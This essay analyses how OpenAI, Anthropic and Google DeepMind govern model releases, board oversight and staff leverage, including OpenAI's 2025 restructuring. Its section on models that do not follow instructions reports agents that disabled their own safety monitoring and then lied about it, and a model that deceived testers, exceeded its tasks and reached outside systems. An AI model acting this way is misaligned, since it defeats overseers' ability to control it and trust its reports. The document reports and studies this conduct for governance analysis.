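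In the best-known departures of 2026, two employees criticized the companies they left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

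Neither departure threatened to stop a company's work, because a large developer can manage without almost any one employee, and people who have already left can't withhold their labour. The departures affected public opinion instead. Attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, and Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, while judging current models low-risk. No public evidence links either resignation to a change in a board or to a decision about a particular model.

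Such a resignation could still affect a later decision by showing directors what to investigate. Robinson's complaint would naturally lead a director to ask how OpenAI had written its safety reports and what earlier drafts had contained. But the board would be better informed only if a director followed up, which the departing employee cannot force.

The two episodes also differ in whom the staff opposed. In 2023 they sided with the chief executive against the directors, and executives helped to organise them. Coxon and Robinson objected to how the companies' leaders were behaving. Employees organising against management would have no such help, and would often be asking colleagues to accept a lower share price. Staff have shown that they can help a chief executive defeat a board, but it is much less clear whether they can make one adopt a costly safety measure.

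Leaving can even make that harder. In October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, and the 50 most worried about safety take this advice one at a time. The company keeps 95% of its researchers and loses its most likely internal critics. If the same 50 made up most of the team that tests new models and threatened to leave together, they might be able to delay a launch, provided management could not release the model without their tests. Anthropic's employees have another reason to stay, because Rijo reports that they lose their new voting shares if they join a competitor, and with them any say over changes to the Trust.

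### Whether Claude could replace departing staff

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders have usually needed many people to cooperate with them, and those people could refuse. They warn that if AI systems do the work instead, a leader may need the consent of far fewer people. At an AI developer, this would weaken its researchers' power to resist both executives and directors.

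Figures published by Anthropic seem to support this. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

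The first figure measures who wrote the code and the second how much was written, but neither measures how well the company would work without the engineers who choose what to build, direct Claude and review the results. An engineer who now supervises many AI agents may write very little code and still be difficult to replace.

The 26% figure is more relevant to staff leverage, because leading a project takes some of the judgment that makes senior staff valuable. But Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models, which may misjudge how much Claude contributed, and Claude worked under human supervision. An average also doesn't show which work remains with people. If Claude leads many routine experiments while a few researchers decide which large training runs are worth the money, those researchers could still halt the company's work. Still, the rise from under 1% in six months suggests that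 any estimate of staff leverage could soon be out of date.

In 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. If the company needed at least 600 people to keep operating, 171 departures, or 22% of the staff, would have been enough to stop it. If automation had reduced that minimum to 100, stopping it would have taken 671 departures, or 87%. The 747 would still have been enough, so automation would have defeated the threat only if OpenAI could have operated with the other 23 employees. Much less automation would defeat a smaller protest, and most disagreements about safety are unlikely to unite 87% of a company.

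Automation also gives the remaining experts some advantages. A group of 100 can organise more easily than a group of 600. If each researcher can direct many AI agents, a small team can achieve more at a competitor, so the competitor has reason to pay more to recruit it. In the yacht example, automation raises *r*, what the owner could earn with a replacement, but it may also raise *w*, the chef's outside offer. The owner gains only if *r* rises by more than *w*.

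The best evidence of whether staff have lost leverage would come from departures. Anthropic could compare how long teams took to recover after losing a senior member in 2024 with how long similar teams took after a loss in late 2026. If the later teams recovered much faster, with no extra hiring and no drop in quality, staff would probably have lost leverage. The company has published no such comparison.

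If staff lose leverage, directors will not necessarily gain it. With AI agents keeping the company running, a board that dismissed its chief executive could more safely ignore a walkout, but only if the new chief executive controlled the agents and understood the work. A chief executive who wanted to evade the board could also give agents a task that employees had refused to do. The agents would need a great deal of compute, so a company that replaced researchers with them would depend more on its computing suppliers.

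## Who decides how a model behaves and when it is released

Employees follow a written procedure that determines whether directors take part in a decision about a model, and most of these decisions involve no power struggle between directors and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic give ordinary release decisions to executives, while Google DeepMind does not publicly identify who makes them.

### From test results to a release

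Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the company will not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.

OpenAI staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews both, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Sam Altman or a delegate then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight" and can order a halt, but a release does not need its approval.

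OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, gives directors a similar role in changes to the framework. Several senior officers and the advisory group can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight".

Executives can also reorganise the teams that run the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

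Anthropic's procedure centres on Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, company experts assess the models and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust promptly afterwards.

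Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, so a model released the day after one report could be on sale for almost six months before the next. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed in public. The policy does not require executives to show that analysis to directors first, although Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly.

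The board and the Trust must both approve Anthropic's decision to go ahead when it rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. This is the only point in the policy at which the trustees themselves can stop a model, and it gives them more direct power than their right to elect directors.

The responsible scaling officer, an executive, largely controls when this exception applies, because the officer makes "judgment calls" on what the policy means. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the trigger as a decision based "partly" on marginal risk, but the July text requires the marginal-risk argument to play a "major role". If the officer thinks it plays only a minor role, the executives can decide alone. Anthropic's first two responsible scaling officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, both belong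 to Founder LLC, the co-founders' company that holds most of the general shareholder votes.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds, or uses it internally for high-risk work. The framework does not specify which person, committee or board this is. Its governance section is a single paragraph, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin".

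Google's unnamed decision-makers may also consider that competitors' public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic requires approval from its board and Trust when this reasoning matters most to the decision.

| Developer | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | The board's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | A committee of the Foundation's board oversees decisions and can order a halt |
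| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from colleagues | The policy names no separate body | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Executives tell the board and Trust afterwards, and need their approval only when marginal risk plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, with outside experts as needed | Not public | An unnamed "governance function" | The framework gives the board no stated part in releases |

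Anthropic's directors have more control over the policy than over individual models. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. It adopted the last while Jay Kreps's seat was empty and the Trust's directors lacked a majority, though there is no sign that this affected the result. The board could remove the trustees' right to approve marginal-risk decisions, since it must consult them about changes but does not need their consent.

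### The rules a model follows

Employees write OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the two companies want their models to behave. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 names Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, as the main author. Kaplan and Christopher Olah, both members of Founder LLC, also contributed.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to need its board's approval to change the document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic's scaling policy requires a board vote on changes to the policy itself but has no such requirement for changes to the constitution. Similarly, OpenAI's governance framework requires revisions to the framework to go to directors, but not revisions to the Model Spec. Directors at either company could demand a say, but they would first have to notice that a change mattered.

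In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). General principles may suit a capable model better than detailed rules, but they leave more decisions to the staff who train the model to follow them. A director who approved of all five values would still know little about how the model would answer a particular request.

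Someone can also change a model's behaviour without editing the published rules. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish those instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

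xAI did not name the person responsible, and it is not public what the company's directors knew or when they learned of it. If its explanation is correct, one employee with the right access briefly controlled what Grok told its users, at a company where Elon Musk held both the formal rights and the top executive post. Outsiders could not check whether a more senior person had asked for the change.

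Anthropic plans a safeguard that could catch this kind of tampering. Once its models can automate or greatly speed up AI research, it intends to keep records of all critical development work. AI systems would search the records for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from the constitution. Anthropic also recommends that every developer at that stage limit what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with models. That would protect directors as well as users, because a chief executive could otherwise give a model instructions that the board never saw.

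### What directors did not hear

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner says the company did not tell her and other directors beforehand. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board, so some members presumably knew, but they failed to tell the directors whose job was to oversee them.

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and had already made similar models available to software developers, so executives could reasonably have thought that a new way of using them did not need the board's attention. They badly underestimated ChatGPT's importance, but a rule requiring them to report only important launches might not have helped, because they would have used the same judgment to decide which launches were important. The available accounts do not establish who gave the final approval or whether anyone suggested telling the whole board.

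A second incident involved GPT-4 before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested the model in India before a joint safety board had approved it (Roose, 2024, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*). The safety board was a committee of people from Microsoft and OpenAI, not OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft first denied the claim, then confirmed that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 in a small test.

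Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that an OpenAI employee asked one of the outside directors about the breach just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. It is not public who at Microsoft ordered the test, or whether Altman knew about it by the time of the meeting.

The India test is the more serious of the two for a board, because OpenAI's partner Microsoft ran the model. With better reporting inside OpenAI, the directors would have learned of the test sooner, but they had no authority over Microsoft's employees. They could only have asked OpenAI's executives to enforce whatever the two companies' agreement required.

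Anthropic's current policy makes this kind of silence harder to maintain. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, so many people would know if executives gave the directors a misleading account. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly summary. At least one director must be able to receive complaints about the responsible scaling officer. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

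These measures address the first gap between a board and a model, that directors may not know what the company is doing. They work best when an employee recognises a breach, but OpenAI was able to launch ChatGPT without telling its board and without anyone having to break a rule.

### Two halts announced by the companies' leaders

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned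 tasks.

Under OpenAI's procedure, the decision belonged to Altman or a delegate. The public reports do not establish which of them made it, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the safety committee learned of the test results before or after the decision. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies do not have to publish much.

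The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than it first appears. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision still shows that OpenAI's managers will cancel a planned launch because of test results, which some critics might have doubted.

OpenAI had already slowed its work on the Astra models that summer. During an internal test of hacking abilities, an unreleased model gained access to systems outside the company, which OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after setting stricter safety and security requirements.

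By then OpenAI had a second concern. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it stopped internal work that did not meet tighter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both developments as evidence of growing risk. A board vote on release would have come too late to prevent the incident, because the model had reached other organisations' computers before OpenAI released it.

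On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

It is not public whether Amodei's fellow directors voted on the delay, or whether the trustees asked for it or heard about it in advance. The scaling policy did not require a vote. Anthropic clarified in April that it may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one.

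The delay may have little practical effect. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Neither halt tests whether a board can stop a model against management's wishes, because in both cases the company's leaders presented the halt as their own policy. The most useful missing facts are when the directors and trustees first discussed each problem and whether executives still planned to go ahead at the time.

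### Informed directors with no set moment to decide

The second gap remains even if directors receive every report. The company may not need their approval to launch, unless one of them forces a vote beforehand.

Whoever writes the release procedure decides which side needs a majority, and this can change the outcome even when board members' views stay the same. Suppose all seven members of a board attend a meeting about a risky model. Three want to stop the launch, three want to go ahead and one abstains. If management may launch unless the board objects, the motion to stop the launch fails because it has only three of the four votes it needs, so management may go ahead. If management needs the board's approval, the motion to launch fails for the same reason, and the model stays unreleased.

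Directors also need to know more to stop a launch by objecting than by withholding approval. An uninformed board can withhold approval until it sees evidence, but it must find a reason before it can object. In Aghion and Tirole's model, uninformed directors would go along with management under either procedure, but a required vote would give them a regular occasion to inform themselves.

Under Anthropic's ordinary procedure, executives decide first and send directors the Risk Report afterwards, so a director who objects has to reverse a decision the chief executive has already made. This is harder if the model is already on sale, because customers will depend on it. The board and the Trust may also consider a report before outside reviewers have finished. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic hopes to move towards having them finish first, but does not yet require it.

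There are good reasons not to ask part-time directors to vote on every model. OpenAI launched at least three in September 2026. Directors might soon approve models without reading the reports, and executives could more easily blame the board if something went wrong. Requiring a vote only for models that cross a danger threshold would reduce the burden, but the people running the tests would then strongly influence whether the board voted.

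A board vote during training might be more useful than one just before launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* that summer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If the new version required directors to approve that documentation for the largest runs, they would have a set point at which to decide, before the company had spent most of the money and promised customers a product.

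### Instructions that a model does not follow

A model might not behave as its developer's board and managers intend, even if the board knows everything the managers know, votes in time and has their full cooperation. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

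Changing a company's voting rules cannot close this third gap. Managers can decline to release a model they cannot direct, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and a board can insist that they withhold it. Withholding a model from release is less effective if the company already uses it internally, where it may help write software and run experiments.

The problem can also affect the board through the evidence that directors receive. Anthropic says in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind a risk assessment while being capable of manipulating the results, and it recommends that developers at that stage treat much of their key evidence as possibly suspect. A director would then need to ask whether the model under review had passed its tests and which findings people had checked without relying on that model.

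## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a test of outside enforcement

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for written promises about who would control the company and its safety decisions. Those promises make OpenAI the best available test of the view that board rights are effective only when an outsider can enforce them.

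### From the 2024 plan to the settlement

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that holds charitable assets in California, so both states supervise it. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Her legal role was to represent the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

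OpenAI published its plan that December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an assessment by critics, points out that the plan would also have ended nearly all of the authority that attorneys general had over the business. They supervise charities, and the nonprofit would have become an ordinary minority shareholder, with a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion.

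Opposition grew in April 2025, when Oliver Hart and more than 30 others published their open letter and a separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still disputed the petition, accusing the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

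Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The public campaign may have helped, but the officials had leverage that the campaigners lacked. Investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI missed its restructuring deadlines, and a lawsuit by either state might have made it miss them.

Bargaining over the details lasted until October. In September, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. Bonta's office and OpenAI then agreed to a memorandum dated 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two documents.

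### The Foundation's rights over the company

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company through special Class N shares (unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name). While the Foundation holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its most important assets, or create new shares that vote on directors.

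Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter lets shareholders, as well as the Foundation, remove directors. This takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's ordinary shares give it some protection against such a vote. When the restructuring closed, it held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders need 90% of their combined votes (66.7/74), which they cannot reach without Microsoft. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need 78%. The Foundation would still choose the replacement for any director they removed.

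The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a significant cut in its Class N rights, or a move of its own or the company's headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense but cannot veto it, so an attorney general who objected would have to negotiate or go to court. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

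Other conditions give officials regular information about the company. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors must be available twice a year. The company must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year. But neither the company nor the Foundation has to notify California before releasing a model or dismissing a chief executive.

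### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so the commercial company cannot abolish it. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

It is less clear whether the committee must approve anything in advance. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, "consistent with current practice". OpenAI's published procedure lets the chief executive release a model unless the committee intervenes, so the approval right may amount to a right to object. A board decision of September 2024 sets out the committee's powers in detail, but OpenAI had still not published it when Not For Private Gain asked for it in November 2025.

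The settlement also requires the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. In the earlier example of a risky launch worth 100 to shareholders, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the 100. They could still approve the launch if they thought it served the mission, which they might well think because a useful model can benefit many people. The rule therefore leaves directors a good deal of freedom to decide what the mission requires. It also does not expressly cover lobbying and other decisions where profit and mission might conflict.

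The committee's chair may not sit on the commercial board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The Foundation can also use the company's models, research and employees free of charge. If the company disputes what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to have engineers repeat a test that produced worrying results. But the memorandum does not specify a staff or budget for the committee, and Not For Private Gain doubted that part-time directors could supervise a company of thousands of people without full-time help.

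### The same rights in November 2023

| Right | November 2023 | Since October 2025 | Weakness it addresses | Weakness it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the company's leaders | The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive directly, and no shareholder could remove a director | The Foundation appoints the company's directors; it or two thirds of shareholders can remove them | A majority of the company's directors must now be independent of management | The Foundation has less direct control, and most of its directors sit on both boards |
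| Stopping a model | The full board, by majority | The Safety and Security Committee can order a halt | A specific body now has this task | The committee has to learn of the danger in time |
| Information | Outside directors relied on what executives told them | The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings; the Foundation can call on staff and research | Outside directors can check more for themselves | Executives could still keep something from both boards |
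| Financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | About 26% at closing, plus a right to more shares | The nonprofit has far more money of its own | It now gains more from the company's growth |
| Outside enforcement | General charity law | Written promises, notice and regular meetings | Officials have specific terms to enforce | They cannot make staff stay |

The gains in information are substantial, but they would not necessarily have prevented what Toner says happened in 2022, when executives launched ChatGPT without telling the board. The chair sees what the company's directors see, so if the directors were not told of an important launch, the chair might not hear of it either.

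None of the conditions addresses the threat of a mass staff departure, which defeated the board in 2023. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss Altman and the company's directors refused, it would also have to replace the directors first.

During the five-day crisis, the directors considered a merger with Anthropic. Under one of the conditions, the Foundation would probably now have to notify California 21 days before agreeing to such a merger. The delay protects the public from a hasty sale, but it also prevents the directors from using a quick merger in an emergency.

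### Two directors out of eleven

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The settlement gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its own board.

In July 2026 the Foundation added two finance executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined both boards. That left Kolter as the only one of ten directors who did not sit on both. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a director, a member of the safety committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board. OpenAI had earlier said it would meet this condition by having a Foundation director give up a seat on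 the company's board. By appointing a newcomer instead, it met the deadline without reducing the number of directors on both boards.

Two of the eleven Foundation directors, Kolter and Christiano, now do not sit on the commercial board. If all eleven vote, they need the support of four directors who do sit on it to win. They have more influence on the committee, but the memorandum does not stop the full board from changing the committee's other members.

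Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A director with these views and this background is more likely than most to recognise a dangerous test result and object to a release. He also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which his appointment alone does not provide.

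OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards as a way to avoid fragmented governance and advance the mission and the business together. The overlap does help directors learn about the company, because they attend its meetings. But they may also come to share management's aims, and they will then seldom use what they know to overrule management.

Nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She told Stokel-Walker that the overlap between the two boards still worries her, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general tried to limit this risk by requiring annual training for directors who serve on both boards. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training. The compliance officer is an odd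 choice, because the training is meant to help directors set the company's interests aside.

The company's board also decides which of its members are independent. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the settlement, reports that trial documents showed Adam D'Angelo holding shares in the chip company Cerebras. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the settlement. Taylor runs Sierra, another company that works with OpenAI. OpenAI counts both men as independent directors. Neither connection shows that a director acted improperly, but an outside judge might have reached a different conclusion about their independence.

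The Foundation now has a large financial interest too. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion on those shares, 34 times the $41 million it gave in grants in 2025.

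Not For Private Gain also fears that the rights to more shares will make the committee favour speed, because they pay out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, an average of about 16.6% a year. This seems to give the committee little reason to avoid a short delay, since the payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years. The committee would have more reason to avoid abandoning a profitable line of research.

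### A year without a known halt

The Safety and Security Committee is not publicly known to have ordered OpenAI to halt a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes this as the company's own choice. The committee may have pressed for the decision in private, or management may have acted before the committee needed to.

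The Hugging Face incident, in which an unreleased model gained access to outside computers during a test, is more informative. The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have required better containment beforehand. It is not public whether its members knew how the company ran such tests. If they did not, they had the same problem as the outside directors of 2022, and if they knew and were satisfied, their judgment was at fault.

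California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 and served an investigative subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

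The lawsuit supports the third view's claim that officials will do what private overseers might not. How much the settlement contributed depends on the legal basis of the case. If Bonta relies on the 2025 promises, a court may soon decide how much they require. If he relies on laws that apply to every company, he could have brought much the same case against a developer with no nonprofit. Even then, the settlement may have helped him by giving his office regular access to OpenAI's managers.

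Suing after an incident is also slower than intervening beforehand. To prevent harm, officials would need to know about a dangerous test while OpenAI was preparing it, and they are unlikely to learn of it at quarterly meetings unless someone at the company brings it up. Not For Private Gain suggested that the attorneys general require the committee to record its decisions on important models in writing when it makes them. The memorandum does not require such records, which would let officials check whether members had considered only the mission.

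### Who can enforce the mission after Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued as a private citizen to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. His attempt was the most determined and best-funded so far, but a federal jury found against him in May 2026, so the restructuring stayed in place. The verdict does not settle whether another private person could sue, but it leaves the two attorneys general as the people best able to hold the Foundation to its mission.

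The settlement gives private critics no new right to sue. The California memorandum applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, and does not decide anyone's rights in other litigation. Disputes between the two go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A researcher, customer or campaign group that thinks the committee has failed in its duty can complain to the attorneys general but cannot make them act.

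During the trial of Musk's lawsuit, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the settlement in light of the evidence. A private lawsuit can therefore help public enforcement even if the plaintiff loses, by bringing out documents and testimony that officials might not otherwise see.

Supporters think the attorneys general negotiated a good settlement. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed it for keeping a nonprofit in control while letting the company compete. He has a strong case if the settlement is compared with the December 2024 plan. Even Not For Private Gain, which still considers the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission, calls the result "a substantial improvement" on that plan.

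Before the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit controlled the management of the whole business, and its duty to the mission covered every decision. Now its special authority is mainly over safety and who sits on the company's board. It also lost its claim to govern artificial general intelligence if OpenAI builds it. The attorneys general have authority over less of the business than before, though they may supervise the remaining part more actively because they have specific promises to check.

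The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The events of 2023 partly support him, because the nonprofit's board used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but could not make the dismissal last. He goes too far if he means that the new rights are worthless, because the committee can stop a release without dismissing a popular chief executive.

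The protection also depends on who holds office in two states. The California memorandum has no end date and neither side can terminate it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to end it. The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares, and nine of its eleven directors sit on the board of the company it controls through those shares. California's attorney general would probably get 21 days' notice of such a decision, and would have that time to decide whether to challenge it in court.

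## What a board seat gives an outside party that owns little of the company

Some people fear that advanced AI will leave a rival company, a government or the general public behind. They propose giving that party a seat on a leading developer's board to guarantee it a share of control. The party would choose one director, unlike the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust, which can each choose most of a board. The best evidence of what a minority of directors can achieve comes from outside AI.

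### Worker directors in Germany

German stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. From 1952, workers elected at least a third of the supervisory board at almost every stock corporation. In August 1994 a reform ended this requirement for new stock corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it permanently for existing ones.

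Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. They compared companies incorporated in the two years before it with those incorporated in the two years after. Their main wage results cover 229 companies. The cutoff was a last-minute political compromise, and they found no sign that founders had delayed incorporation to avoid worker directors.

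Older companies might pay differently for reasons unrelated to worker directors, so the economists also compared older and younger limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. If older stock corporations paid 3% more than younger ones, and older limited liability companies paid 2% more than younger ones, worker directors would account for only the remaining 1 percentage point.

Estimates that adjust for the kinds of people each company employed put the effect of worker directors on pay at between 0.4% and 2.3%, too little to distinguish from zero. Simpler comparisons ruled out an effect above 4%. Workers did not receive a larger share of the companies' income, and profits did not measurably change. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital per employee, although some economists had predicted that owners would invest less.

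Jäger and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small effect. The owners' representatives always keep control of the board. Even at companies with more than 2,000 employees, where workers elect half the supervisory board, the chair usually represents shareholders and can break a tie. Supervisory boards also do not set wages directly, and worker directors owe their duty to the company, as directors in Delaware do.

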